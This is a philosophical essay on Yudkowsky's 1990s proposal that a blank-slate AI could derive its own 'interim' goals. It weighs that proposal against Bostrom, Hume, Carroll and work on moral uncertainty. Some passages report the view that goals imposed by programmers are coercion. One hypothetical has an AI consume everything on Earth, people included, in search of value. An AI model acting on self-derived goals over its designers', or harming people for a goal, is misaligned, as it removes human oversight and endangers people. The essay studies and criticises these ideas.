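Circles of beliefs differ from circles of instrumental goals for the same reason. Atkinson and Peijnenburg consider three statements about a man called Peter: that he has read parts of Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, that he is a philosopher, and that he knows that Kant defended the synthetic a priori. Each makes another more likely, in a circle. Using invented but plausible conditional probabilities, they calculate probabilities of 0.711, 0.679 and 0.684 for the statements without first assuming a probability for any of them. This works because each statement has some chance of being true even if the one that supports it is false. If each statement were true exactly when the next one was, all three would have the same probability, but the circle would not determine what it was. Similarly, the two goals with links of weight 1 must have the same value,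 but the links do not determine what it is.

Values can grow without limit along an endless chain of goals, whereas probabilities in a chain of beliefs cannot exceed 1. With weights of 0.95, a goal worth 1 could serve a goal worth 1.05, which serves one worth 1.11, and so on, with the goal 100 links after the first worth about 169. These values satisfy the equation at every link and never fade to zero. But −1, −1.05, −1.11 and so on satisfy it too, so a system would still have no reason to pursue the first goal rather than avoid it.

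*A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* disputes that the bacteria example shows a regress at work, because someone who knows the two conditional probabilities can deduce the final probability by ordinary algebra. The conditional probabilities then justify the final one, and they may rest on basic beliefs, as a foundationalist would expect. If each belief instead depended on the next one for its justification, the old worry would return, because every justification would depend on a further one.

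The objection seems right about where the justification comes from, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg come close to conceding it when they say that the conditional probabilities carry the empirical content. Researchers find these probabilities by counting bacteria. But the contrast with goals does not depend on who is right about the regress. Observation can also supply the weights in a network of goals. For example, it can show how often good health leads to higher earnings, and so how well the first goal serves the second. To add anything like the 0.04, it would have to show that health is worth something apart from what it leads to.

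### Coherence as a source of value

A defender of the 1996 proposal could reject the assumption that links between goals only pass value on. Coherentists about knowledge think a belief can gain support from its place in a system of beliefs that fit together, rather than from a separate foundation. A coherentist about ends could say that a set of goals deserves pursuit because its members support one another, even if none has value on its own. This is probably the most charitable reading of Yudkowsky's remark that the system justifies itself as a whole.

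People do seem to reason about their ends in roughly this way. Richardson (1994) argued that we can determine our final goals rationally. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* draws on Aristotle's account of practical wisdom to propose making an end more specific in whatever way best fits all of one's other ends. For example, a musician who also wants to raise children may decide that a successful career means teaching and playing locally, not touring. In ethics, John Rawls gave the name "reflective equilibrium" to the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree. Any of these can change, so none has to serve as the foundation for the rest.

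Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, explained how someone could have a reason to adopt a new final end. His example is Kate, a teenager who does not know what she wants to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She chooses surgery and comes to pursue it for its own sake. Schmidtz called her goal of settling on a career a "maieutic" end, from the Greek for midwifery, because people achieve such an end by acquiring other ends.

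Schmidtz argued that Kate can choose surgery in order to settle on a career without surgery being a mere means to having one, because the reasons for choosing an end can differ from the reasons for pursuing it. If she wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. But she achieves the goal of settling on a career as soon as she chooses one, and her reasons for practising surgery remain after that. Schmidtz gave his own work as another example. He may have cultivated a love of writing because it would help him get a job at a research university, but that does not mean he would stop wanting to write when he retired.

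This adds something to the equation, in which b never changes. Surgery starts with only the value it has as a way to settle on a career, and ends up with a value of its own. A system that could do this would not be stuck with its original final goals. But Kate already wanted a career. If she had not cared about having one, choosing surgery would have served no purpose of hers. The interim goal resembles a maieutic end, since both are goals of acquiring a goal. One difference is that Kate can make surgery her goal by deciding on it, whereas Yudkowsky's system is looking for a goal whose value does not depend on its decision.

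The coherentist needs mutual support to create value where there was none. The equation can represent this with an extra term. Suppose the system gives health and money a bonus each for supporting each other, equal to the product of the two weights, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Then

h = 0.81 + 0.9m and m = 0.81 + 0.9h

and both goals are worth 8.1. The system now has positive values although neither goal had an a priori value. But the bonus does the same work as b. If the designer had made it a penalty of 0.81, both goals would be worth −8.1, and without any bonus they would be worth zero. The value comes from the rule that mutual support counts in favour of goals, so the designer has moved the a priori value from the goals into the links.

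A coherentist could fairly answer that this rule is not a goal. The original question was about a system that gives no a priori value to any *goal*, and a preference for coherence might be part of reasoning itself, like the requirement that beliefs be consistent. If so, the system literally meets Yudkowsky's condition. But even if reasoning includes such standards, which is a separate dispute, coherence is not enough to decide what to pursue. Health and money support each other, but so do illness and poverty, because sick people find it harder to earn and poor people fall ill more often. If those links also have weights of 0.9, a system that considered only mutual support would give illness and poverty the same 8.1.

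Coherent beliefs raise a similar problem. Atkinson and Peijnenburg imagine a fairy tale in which the magical power to turn a prince into a frog passes from parent to child, just as the trait does in the bacteria. The two stories can have exactly the same structure, and we can tell them apart only by observation. People who weigh their ends against one another also rely on more than coherence, because they begin with judgements such as that illness is bad. Schmidtz added that people find themselves with some ends, such as survival and being good at what they do, which give them a fairly stable frame for judging the ends they might choose. A blank-slate system has no such judgements or ends. By February 1999 Yudkowsky was defending a different route from a blank slate, which starts from uncertainty about whether any goal has value.

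## The argument for acting as if something has value

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to find its own goals because he saw any goal imposed by a programmer as coercion. In September 1998 Michael Lorrey, another member of the Extropians' list, proposed that an AI should always look for the choice that best served its long-term rational self-interest. Yudkowsky replied that an AI should have no basic rules at all, not even a rule to serve the truth, and that it would "simply have to GUESS", as a philosophically honest human does. Lorrey objected that it must have at least one primary goal. Yudkowsky answered that the programmer did not have to force one on it, and referred Lorrey to the Interim Goal System, part of Yudkowsky's own design.

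Yudkowsky also distrusted inherited human goals. Paul Hughes, in *Singularity of another kind* (1998), quoted him as saying that people who put survival first are just embracing "a set of genetic puppet strings". Hughes objected that logic also comes from an evolved brain, so a goal produced by "pure logic" would have equally arbitrary origins. This objection is too broad, because arithmetic comes from the same brain and few people think sums are arbitrary. But Yudkowsky still had to show that logic could produce a goal.

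### How the Interim Goal System works

In February 1999 Yudkowsky told Bostrom that certain formal goal systems would generate goals of their own, whatever goals they started with, and that he had a specific formal result to prove it. Bostrom's first response was "What?!?" Yudkowsky then set out the steps for a system that starts with a blank slate. It begins with two propositions that cover every case between them:

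P: there is a goal G whose value is not zero.

Not-P: every goal has a value of zero.

The system does not know how likely P is. If p stands for the unknown probability of P, the probability of not-P is 1 − p. The system then evaluates its options under each proposition. Under not-P all options are worth the same, so that branch never favours one over another. Under P some options may be better than others, and p multiplies the value of all of them equally. Written as an expected utility, the value of an action a is

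EU(a) = p × E[v(a) | P] + (1 − p) × 0 = p × E[v(a) | P]

where E[v(a) | P] is the expected value of the action if P is true. If p is 0.01, every value shrinks to a hundredth of what it would be if P were certain, but the order of the options stays the same. A system that is 99 per cent sure that nothing has value therefore makes the same choices as one that is certain something does. All its options tie only if p is exactly zero.

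Yudkowsky stressed that the system can "act as if" P is true without assuming it. Its estimate of P stays at 0.01. Similarly, someone hurrying to catch a train that may already have left can choose between two roads to the station as if the train were still there, because her choice makes no difference if it has gone. The comparison is inexact because she would lose time and effort on a wasted trip and might do better to stay at home, whereas wasted effort is no loss if P is false.

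If nothing matters (not-P), doing nothing is worth zero, the same as every other option, so a system has no reason to prefer it. *If Nothing Matters*, an essay by the philosopher Guy Kahane on what would follow from nihilism, makes the same point about people. If nothing matters, they have no reason to despair, to carry on as before, or even to be indifferent.

After these steps, the system knows only that G has a nonzero value, not what state of the world G is or how much it is worth. Yudkowsky said the rest would come from the system's general knowledge. A capable AI would have rules of thumb that apply to any goal, such as "thinking about goal X helps to achieve X". This rule gives a positive value to thinking about G, which becomes the system's first goal. He called the case trivial, but thought that more knowledge would link more subgoals to G in the same way.

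The rule of thumb is not quite enough, because P requires only that the value of G is not zero. The value may be negative, and in the Goal class of 1997 a subgoal that helps to achieve a bad goal is itself bad. If G is as likely to be worth −10 as +10, "think about G" gets an average value of zero from it. The argument needs something that helps whether G is good or bad.

### What finding out is worth

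Learning the answer before acting does help in both cases. Suppose P is true and an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Acting without knowing which has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0, the same as doing nothing. If the system finds out first, it can act only when the answer is +10, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

| Policy | Value if P is certain | Value if p = 0.01 |
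|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Act blindly | 0 | 0 |
| Find out, then act only if the answer is +10 | 5 | 0.05 |

The third policy ranks first whenever p is above zero. This is a more careful version of the 1996 interim goal and no longer requires assuming that some goal has positive value.

The argument also avoids an objection that defeats many arguments from a bare possibility. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, and critics answered that some other god might punish that belief. Similarly, for every possible goal that an action would serve, a system can imagine an opposite goal that the action would frustrate. If it has no reason to think one more likely than the other, the two cancel out. But they cancel out only if the system fixes its action in advance. If it first finds out which goal has value, it can act on what it learns,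 gaining in the good case and avoiding the loss in the bad one.

Inquiry might also be good or bad in itself. For example, silence might be the only thing of value, in which case every calculation does harm. If the system thinks inquiry is equally likely to have a value of +3 or −3 in itself, these average to zero and the 5 remains. If it expects inquiry to do 2 units of harm on balance, the policy is still worth 3 if something has value. The harm also counts only if something has value, so the policy's expected value is p × (5 − harm). For any p above zero, then, the policy is worthwhile only if the expected harm is less than 5. But the system has to compare the harm with the 5 before it knows what has value, and so before it knows what either number measures.

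The example also assumes that inquiry gives the right answer. Suppose it does so with probability q, whichever answer is right. Then acting only on a favourable answer is worth

0.5 × q × 10 + 0.5 × (1 − q) × (−10) = 10q − 5

This is 5 for a perfect method, 2.5 for one that is right three times out of four, and 0 for one that does no better than a coin toss.

The hardest question for the argument is whether any method does better than a coin toss. Medical evidence doesn't help, because it doesn't change utilities. To bear on a goal's value, evidence must be more likely if the goal is good than if it is bad. In Yudkowsky's example of what might count, an AI has the initial goal "make humans happy" and knows that its programmers added it. That would be enough for the AI to form an independent interim value for the goal, "probably but not necessarily positive". The programmers' choice would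 then be evidence about value. Suppose the AI thinks that programmers would add the goal with a probability of 0.8 if human happiness is worth +10 and 0.4 if it is worth −10. If it starts by giving the two cases equal chances, it should then believe that happiness is good with a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds, and expect making humans happy to be worth about 3.3.

But the AI can't get the 0.8 and the 0.4 from anything it observes. If human goals serve evolution's ends, as Yudkowsky thought, programmers would want people to be happy whether or not happiness had value. The two probabilities would then be the same, and the chances would stay equal. To use human goals as evidence, the AI needs some reason to think that people tend to want what has value, and Yudkowsky's distrust of those goals suggested otherwise.

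A defender can reply that the system doesn't need to know that evidence exists, because a mind far more intelligent than any human might find a kind that nobody has thought of. If the system gives this a chance of one in a thousand, the search is worth 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 under P, which is still more than zero. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes any value lost by searching much more important. A search that loses 0.01 on the same unknown scale is no longer worthwhile.

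Finally, the system must already choose by expected value. The table shows that the third policy has the highest number, but not why a system that values nothing should pick it. A program could just as well print the table and stop. Yudkowsky wrote the rule into the design. Sullivan's side of the dispute pressed hardest on whether such a rule already gives the system something it values.

### Setting nihilism aside in moral philosophy

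Moral philosophers have a version of the same argument for people. In *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, Jacob Ross (2006) considered theories that make ethical questions seem unimportant. Under some of them, such as nihilism, no action is better or worse than any other. Ross asked whether we should accept such a theory as a basis for action, not whether we should believe it. His answer depends on the theory's probability and on what he called its disparity, the difference between the value of the best option and the average value of the others. If three options have values of 10, 4 and 2 under a theory, its disparity is 10 − 3 = 7. If no option is better than another, the disparity is zero, and Ross argued that we must reject such a theory as a guide to action however probable it is.

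He treated theories with a small disparity differently, because in that case their probabilities matter. One simple way to combine probability and disparity is to multiply them. A theory with a probability of 0.9 and a disparity of 1 then scores 0.9, and a theory with a probability of 0.1 and a disparity of 20 scores 2. By this measure, the less likely theory should guide the choice, because its larger disparity outweighs its lower probability.

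After setting nihilism aside, Ross's readers still have detailed views about what matters, such as that suffering is bad, and they can use those views to decide what to do next. Yudkowsky's blank-slate system, after setting not-P aside, has only the claim that some goal G has a value.

The argument would be pointless if nihilism were absurd, but Kahane thinks that nihilism is fairly likely to be true. He points out that able philosophers have defended each of two claims. J. L. Mackie defended the claim that nothing matters objectively, and philosophers who believe in objective value defend the claim that to matter at all is to matter objectively. Few accept both claims, but together they entail that nothing matters. A high probability of nihilism would not be a problem for Ross or Yudkowsky, since neither needs p to be large, but the value that nihilism assigns to each option could be.

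#### Zero or no value at all

Yudkowsky gave every option a value of zero under not-P, but a nihilist might refuse to do so. In Kahane's account, nihilism denies that anything is good or bad, or better or worse than anything else. Calling two options equally good also ascribes value to them, so such a nihilist would presumably reject that too. Similarly, the number seven has no weight, which is different from weighing zero kilograms, so a brick and the number seven have no average weight.

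*The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (MacAskill, 2013) raised this problem for including moral uncertainty in expected value. If nihilism gives options no value, the equation has a missing number where Yudkowsky had a zero, so the sum is undefined even if the probability of nihilism is one in a million. MacAskill called nihilism infectious because this one theory, which almost nobody believes, removes the ranking that all the other theories share.

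This is the difference between an unranked system and one that values everything at zero, but within a hypothesis that the system is unsure about. The difference matters when the missing numbers are filled in. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe a way to do this for theories that leave some options unranked. The decision-maker considers every way of filling the gaps with numbers that is consistent with the theory. One option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them. They expect this to work tolerably well for views with a few gaps. For example, someone may have no ranking between being an excellent clarinettist and being an excellent philosopher, but still prefer being an outstanding clarinettist to being a mediocre philosopher. For views on which hardly anything is comparable, there are so many ways to fill the gaps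 that almost no pair of options ends up ranked. They illustrate this with a person who is 99.99 per cent sure of utilitarianism and gives the other 0.01 per cent to a view on which nobody's wellbeing can be compared with anyone else's.

Nihilism, read as the view that options can't be compared, is the extreme case. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that giving her sister penicillin is 10 units better than withholding it, and gives nihilism the remaining 1 per cent. Nihilism doesn't rank the two options, so any values for them are consistent with it. One assignment of values makes withholding better by 1,000. Giving then leads by 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 on the first view, and withholding leads by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 on the second, so withholding wins by 0.1. Other assignments favour giving, so neither option is better overall. If nihilism is instead read as the view that the options tie, their values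 under it must be equal. Nihilism then cancels out, as Yudkowsky claimed, and giving wins by 9.9.

The obvious repair is to ignore any theory that doesn't rank the options at hand. For example, one such rule is to prefer A to B if at least one theory you take seriously ranks A above B and none ranks B above A. MacAskill argued that the principle Ross relied on conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and leads to cycles of preference. The rule above can produce such cycles. Suppose that three theories each rank only one pair of options. The first ranks A above B, the second ranks B above C, and the third ranks C above A. Under the rule, someone who takes all three seriously must prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so whichever option she chooses, there is another she should have preferred.

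A narrower rule escapes the cycle by ignoring only theories that rank no options. Under this rule, Yudkowsky's system could ignore nihilism, but not a view that adds a single exception to nihilism, such as the view that a universe of pure bliss is better than one of pure agony and nothing else compares with anything. That view ranks no options involving penicillin, so it makes the choice undefined just as nihilism did. It seems odd that one comparison between two distant universes should make so much difference to a choice about medicine.

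For an actual machine, the programmer settles the matter by choosing what value to store for not-P. A program that stores zero will act as if P is true. Yudkowsky's original question required that acting this way be correct, which depends on whether zero is the right value. His cancellation is sound if all options tie when nothing matters, but if they are not comparable, the zero is a convenience with no justification.

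#### Small chances of enormous value

Acting on a value of 0.05, which exists only if a 1 per cent possibility is true, may look reckless. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss a similar worry, which they call fanaticism. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.99, and gives 1 per cent to an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong. The expected value of lying is then minus infinity, however small the 1 per cent becomes. Ross had suggested either accepting this conclusion or giving such theories no more than an infinitely small probability. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject both. They think it is too confident to give a view a probability of zero, because that means being certain that no evidence could ever support it. And if Doug also gives some chance to a view on which it is infinitely wrong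 not to save the ten, both options may be infinitely bad or infinitely good, and expected value can no longer rank them.

Their main reply is that the problem also arises for uncertainty about facts, and that a solution there would probably work for moral uncertainty too. They admit that nobody has found a fully satisfactory one. They also argue that high stakes should count. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, this possibility would have outweighed everything else in deciding whether to go ahead. It would have been absurd to conclude from this that destroying the planet was not so bad.

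Fanaticism does no harm when the system is weighing P against not-P. If P is false, nothing has value, so the system loses nothing of value by acting on a 1 per cent chance of P. Fanaticism becomes a problem when the system weighs hypotheses that all assume P. Suppose that, given P, the system is 99.9 per cent sure that the value at stake is 10, for better or worse, and thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance that it is a million. Investigating the first hypothesis is worth 0.999 × 5, or about 5, while investigating the second is worth 0.001 × 500,000, or 500. If the system can investigate only one, it will choose the far-fetched one.

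People resist such conclusions partly by comparing the hypothesis with things they already value. A blank-slate system doesn't value anything yet, and may not even have a common scale for comparing hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis says only joy has value and another says only knowledge does. Neither determines how many units of joy equal one unit of knowledge, yet multiplying the values in the second hypothesis by a hundred can reverse the system's choice. Some philosophers try to fix the scale by finding a comparison on which two theories agree, but these two share none. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend a scale that is independent of any particular theory. The system would also have to know, before it started, where each hypothesis falls on that scale.

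### Value that exists only for someone

An early objection on the list came from *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Fabulich, 1999), which complained that Yudkowsky's argument allowed only for "objective meaning" or no meaning at all. Some goals may instead have value for one agent and not for another. Fabulich argued that this possibility can't be ignored, because it implies that there are particular things he should do, which may differ from what an AI should do. He imagined an AI that breaks him down for spare parts. The AI might be right to give this a positive value while he is right to give it a negative one, in which case he would be right not to help build the AI.

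P and not-P still cover every case, because a goal with value for one agent has value. But Yudkowsky had treated P as if it meant that one goal had value for everyone, and Fabulich was right that it need not. The difference affects what a person should do. Suppose Fabulich gives a probability of 0.3 to value that is the same for everyone, 0.3 to value that depends on the agent, and 0.4 to no value at all, and that helping to build the AI is worth +10 to him in the first case and −20 in the second. The third case again contributes nothing, so the expected value of helping is 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = −3, and he should not help. If he considered only the first and third cases, he would conclude that he should.

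Yudkowsky replied the same day that his old text on interim goals was out of date. He had separated the Interim Goal System from the idea of an objective morality. He wrote that the system assumed nothing about whether value depends on the observer, only that one option in a choice is "most correct", and that Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished.

This reply addresses the AI's decision, but Fabulich had asked about his own. If the most correct option for the AI need not be the most correct for him, his reason for not building the AI is as strong as before. The reply also makes the argument depend more on what the AI is like. If value for an agent comes from what the agent cares about, nothing can have such value for a blank-slate AI, because it cares about nothing. The second case then contains no value for the AI, just like the third, so it can also be ignored in the AI's decision,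 though not in Fabulich's.

Kahane retells a story about the philosopher R. M. Hare, whose young Swiss guest had read Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare asked him what the word "matters" does in our language. They agreed that it expresses concern, and that concern is always somebody's. The guest admitted that he was concerned about many things, and by Hare's account the crisis passed. Derek Parfit thought that Hare should instead have reminded the guest that suffering really does matter. Hare's argument would not work on a blank-slate system, even if he was right about the word, because the system, unlike the guest, is concerned about nothing. Parfit's reminder might work, but only if the system could recognize that suffering matters and would act differently as a result.

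### From interim goals to default goals

Bostrom had already offered a compromise in February 1999. He suggested that designers could give superintelligent minds respect for human rights as a fundamental value, then leave them free to think about morality and change even that value. If an objective morality existed, they would discover it and adjust their values. Yudkowsky said he would accept this as the outcome of the debate, but would prefer designers to shape the AI's knowledge and rules of thumb so that it arrived at the goals they wanted. He used "Arbitrary" for goals that designers impose at the start and "Interim" for goals that follow from what the AI knows. On his account, designers have to protect an Arbitrary goal with special code, and then protect that code with more code, whereas they protect an Interim goal by explaining it to the AI in more detail.

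He worried in particular about an AI with both kinds. It might start with the goal of making humans happy, then derive an Interim version of the same goal with slightly different priorities. He feared that even this trivial conflict could drive it insane. He thought the AI could derive caution without any initial goals. A mistake in changing its own code might shut it down, and a mistake in changing its goals might lead to unlimited catastrophe, so it would be careful until it was intelligent enough to avoid such mistakes. But what counts as a catastrophe depends on what has value, and the death of every human would count as one only if the AI's hypotheses gave enough weight to human lives.

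In the same year, Yudkowsky presented the argument to a wider public in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999, updated 2000). He began by asking what humanity's place in the cosmos is, and answered that our role is to become or create our successors, and that we might live to see "the ultimate ends of existence", whatever they are. In section 2.5, he asked what the meaning of life is, in the practical sense of what the intelligent choice would be. He asked whether an AI with a blank-slate goal system can reason its way to any goal with nonzero value, and answered yes. *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now?*, a question that a reader posted online much later, summarizes the section's conclusion as "the singularity", meaning the creation of minds more intelligent than ours. This fits the argument well, because if finding out what has value comes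 first, and smarter minds would be better at it, then people who are unsure whether anything matters should build smarter minds.

By September 2000, Yudkowsky no longer thought that interim goals were sufficient. He still insisted that an AI needs no initial goals to start running, but he now believed that designers could also give it default goals in case life turned out to have no meaning. Interim goals would appear anyway, he wrote, and a programmer who expected them could make them part of a coherent whole. He was confident of this because he had once professed only interim goals himself, and had since adopted separate goals for objective and subjective morality without, it seemed to him, going back to interim goals alone. One person's report about himself is weak evidence about how an AI would behave.

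Default goals undo the cancellation, because not-P no longer gives every option the same value. Suppose that an AI can search for G in either of two ways. The fast way uses up everything on Earth, including the people, and is worth 5 if P is true. The slow way leaves people unharmed and is worth 4. Without default goals, the AI chooses the fast way, since 5p is greater than 4p at any p above zero. Now suppose that it has a default goal of not harming people, which makes the fast way worth −10 under not-P and the slow way 0. The fast way is better only if

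5p − 10 × (1 − p) > 4p

that is, if p is greater than 10/11, or about 91 per cent. An AI that thinks it only 50 per cent likely that something has value will now leave people alone. The default goal has to count from the beginning for this to work. If the AI consulted it only after the search had shown that life has no meaning, the people would already be dead.

*That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on the change, describes the thought that started it. In 2000 he believed he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was, so nobody could have a legitimate reason to oppose it. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. His answer was that in a meaningless world it would not be right to respect their preferences either. But he saw that such people would have a motive to dispute his project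 now and support another one, which was the kind of conflict he thought he had ruled out. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute and would probably prefer not to die in either case. Fabulich had made much the same point about himself in March 1999.

Yudkowsky wrote that morality slowly became less mysterious to him once he had to specify a fallback morality in enough detail to program it. In January 2002 he still recommended the FAQ to a newcomer on the list, but called it "substantially outdated". In another message he explained that *Creating Friendly AI* had made the FAQ a bit obsolete.

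The 2008 essay attributes the flaw in the argument to an "unconsidered and unjustified equation" of what is right with what a universally compelling argument, one that moves every mind that hears it, would support. If the two were the same, nothing would be right in a world where no argument moves every mind, and every option there would have a value of zero. If they differ, killing people could be wrong even in a world where no argument would stop a blank-slate AI from doing it. Zero might then still describe what the AI has at stake under not-P, but the people deciding whether to build it would be wrong to use that value.

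## The view that some value must be there at the start

Yudkowsky's argument for interim goals starts with a system that already picks the option with the highest expected value. Those who side with Sullivan doubt that any amount of reasoning can replace wanting something in the first place. Their main argument predates the Extropians' list by more than two centuries.

### Why reason alone does not move the will

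In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume set out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act. Demonstrations such as those in mathematics cannot do it. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone only because he wants to know what sum will settle the debt. Reasoning about causes and effects has more influence on action, but Hume wrote that even here the impulse "arises not from reason, but is only directed by it". When people expect pleasure or pain from a thing, they feel drawn to it or repelled by it, and the feeling spreads to whatever they think would cause it. They use reasoning to work out these connections, and they act differently when they reach different conclusions. But if neither the cause nor the effect matters to them, learning that one leads to the other does not move them.

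Hume also denied that reason can oppose a desire. He thought that a desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief, either about what exists or about what will achieve an end. Someone who wants a fruit because it looks delicious stops wanting it on learning that it tastes bad. But he claimed that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. He argued that a desire, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, represents nothing, so it can't be true or false. This argument is doubtful, because wanting one's sister to recover seems to involve representing her recovery. A follower of Hume can reply that valuing her recovery still involves no claim about the world, but that is the point in dispute.

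Modern philosophers use "Humean" for the view that belief cannot motivate action without desire. Constantine Sandis, in *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'* (2009), doubts that Hume fits into the modern debates in which people quote him for this view. Hume also allows that people can acquire new desires. For example, someone who has never tasted a fig may not want figs until they try one. A mind could therefore start with no valued goals and acquire one from experience, provided that its makers had built it to enjoy some things and suffer from others. Hume denies that it could acquire one by reasoning alone, which is the possibility Yudkowsky had asked about.

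Hume thought people believe that reason moves them because some desires, such as benevolence and the love of life, are usually so calm that people mistake them for conclusions of reason. In February 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that he was trying to abolish his survival instinct, because it came from evolution and was unlikely to match the right thing to do. He saw this as following reason, but Hume would have seen a calm desire to do right competing with a more strongly felt desire to live. Yudkowsky's report fits both descriptions, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

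### What a chooser with constant utility does

In March 1999 Bostrom described RatioBot, a simple machine that makes it easier to see what is left when nothing matters more than anything else. RatioBot is a robot in a finite two-dimensional world on a computer screen. It has a long list of possible states of that world, each with a number for its value. A second component simulates every sequence of ten moves, looks up the resulting states in the list, and carries out the sequence that leads to the highest value.

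Suppose that RatioBot can move left, right, up or down, and that every number on its list is 5. All 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences of ten moves tie, but the robot still moves. If its code starts with ten moves left and replaces the best sequence so far only when it finds a higher number, the robot will go left ten times. If the code also replaces the best sequence when the numbers are equal, the robot will carry out the last sequence it checks, which might be ten moves down. The robot's direction can therefore depend on whether one line of code uses "greater than" or "greater than or equal to", although nothing on the list supports either direction.

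Bostrom also described RatioBotII, which looks more than ten moves ahead and sets subgoals for the component that plans the moves. If its list gave every state the same value, no state would be more worth aiming for than another. Looking further ahead would give it more options to compare, but these would also tie.

The constant-utility robot can't break the rule to pick an option with the highest value, because the rule permits all of the robot's million or so sequences. Donald Hubin's *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* recalls a king in a story by Saint-Exupéry who commands only what would happen anyway. Nobody disobeys the king, but he has no authority. Hubin reports that the Humean theory of rationality has looked just as ineffective to some people. The comparison fits the robot, but it is unfair to the theory when someone wants something. A woman who wants her sister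 to live would break the rule by withholding the penicillin.

A robot can always go left without valuing going left, if it does so only to break ties. If a programmer changed the value of one state on the right from 5 to 5.001, the robot would go there whenever it could reach it in ten moves. Any difference in value, however small, overrides the tie-breaking rule, whereas even a weak preference for the left would sometimes outweigh a difference in favor of the right.

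Yudkowsky agreed that ties leave the choice open. He wrote that choices need differences in desirability, as a heat engine needs a difference in temperature, and that if all options really are equally desirable, anyone can impose arbitrary choices on them. But he denied that we know they are equally desirable. For example, he said that joy is more likely to be good than pain. A Humean can ask where this probability comes from. The claim seems obvious to people who already like joy and dislike pain, but a blank-slate system has no such likes or dislikes, and the algebra of the interim goal gives it no reason to rate joy above pain.

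### A rule for action can't be one more premise

A designer might try to solve the problem by adding beliefs to the system, such as "survival is good" and "one should do what is good". Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a dialogue published in 1895, shows why a similar approach fails in logic. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a conclusion about a triangle:

(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

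(B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

(Z) The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles therefore asks it to accept C, which states that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z, so Achilles adds D, which states that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. They continue this way and, by the Tortoise's count, reach a thousand and one steps. Each new sentence describes an inference, but the Tortoise can accept the description without making the inference. To draw any conclusion, a mind has to do more than accept premises.

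James Dreier (1997), in *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality*, applied the point to action. His means/ends rule says that if you desire an end and believe that an action will achieve it, you ought to take that action. A woman might want her sister to live and believe that penicillin will save her, yet not be moved to fetch it. A further desire to follow the rule would not help, because even if she believed that fetching penicillin would satisfy that desire, she would again fail to get from a desire and a belief to an action.

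By 2008 Yudkowsky had come to a similar view about artificial minds. In *Created Already in Motion* he imagined a mind that believes pulling a toddler off the train tracks is "fuzzle". The belief has no effect unless the mind also has a process that sends whatever is fuzzle to the part that acts. Adding a belief that describes this process would not set it running. *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, also from 2008, concludes that no argument could persuade every possible mind, because for any argument that persuades one mind, a designer could in principle build another that responds differently.

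This conclusion concerns all possible minds, including badly built ones. A defender of reason can answer that a mind reasons badly if it ignores a good argument, as the Tortoise does, and that the Tortoise's refusal is no objection to Euclid. The 1996 question was about a mind that reasons perfectly, so it matters little that some other mind could ignore the argument.

The Tortoise's lesson does not prove that a system needs a valued goal either. The system needs a process that leads from evaluations to actions, but the constant-utility RatioBot has such a process and still values nothing above anything else. Dreier's case is also awkward for a strict Humean, because the means/ends rule is part of practical reasoning and no desire can supply it. If reasoning can include that rule, it might also include rules about which ends to have.

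### Bostrom's side of the 1999 exchange

By December 1998, Bostrom was debating Yudkowsky, who assumed that nobody knew what the objective morality was. Bostrom replied that people already know some simple moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. He argued that if it is also good for people now alive to survive, it could be right to delay superintelligence by a year to make their survival much more likely. He thought it did not matter if human morality was an arbitrary effect of evolution, because one could also call the laws of physics arbitrary and they would be no less real.

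Three days later Bostrom (1998) wrote that the designers had two tasks, to define a moral system that valued human survival and to give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He expected it to be able to work out what people mean by "good", but he did not expect the desire to follow from that understanding. In February he repeated that understanding was not enough and that "the will must also be there".

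On 25 February, Bostrom made two objections to the argument for interim goals. He pointed out that if we know nothing about objective values, searching for them might be horribly bad. The argument would therefore recommend nothing. Replying that searching is as likely to be good in itself as bad already assumes an opinion about value. A system that knows nothing about objective values has no more reason to assume equal chances than any others.

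Bostrom also maintained that agents are rational if and only if they maximize expected utility, where their present preferences determine the utilities. If people have considered the long-term consequences and would still rather play the video game *Duke Nukem* than look for objective values, playing is rational for them. By this definition, nothing is rational for a system without preferences, because it has no utilities to maximize. The definition clarifies Bostrom's position but gives Yudkowsky little reason to accept that position, because he thought reason could also judge preferences.

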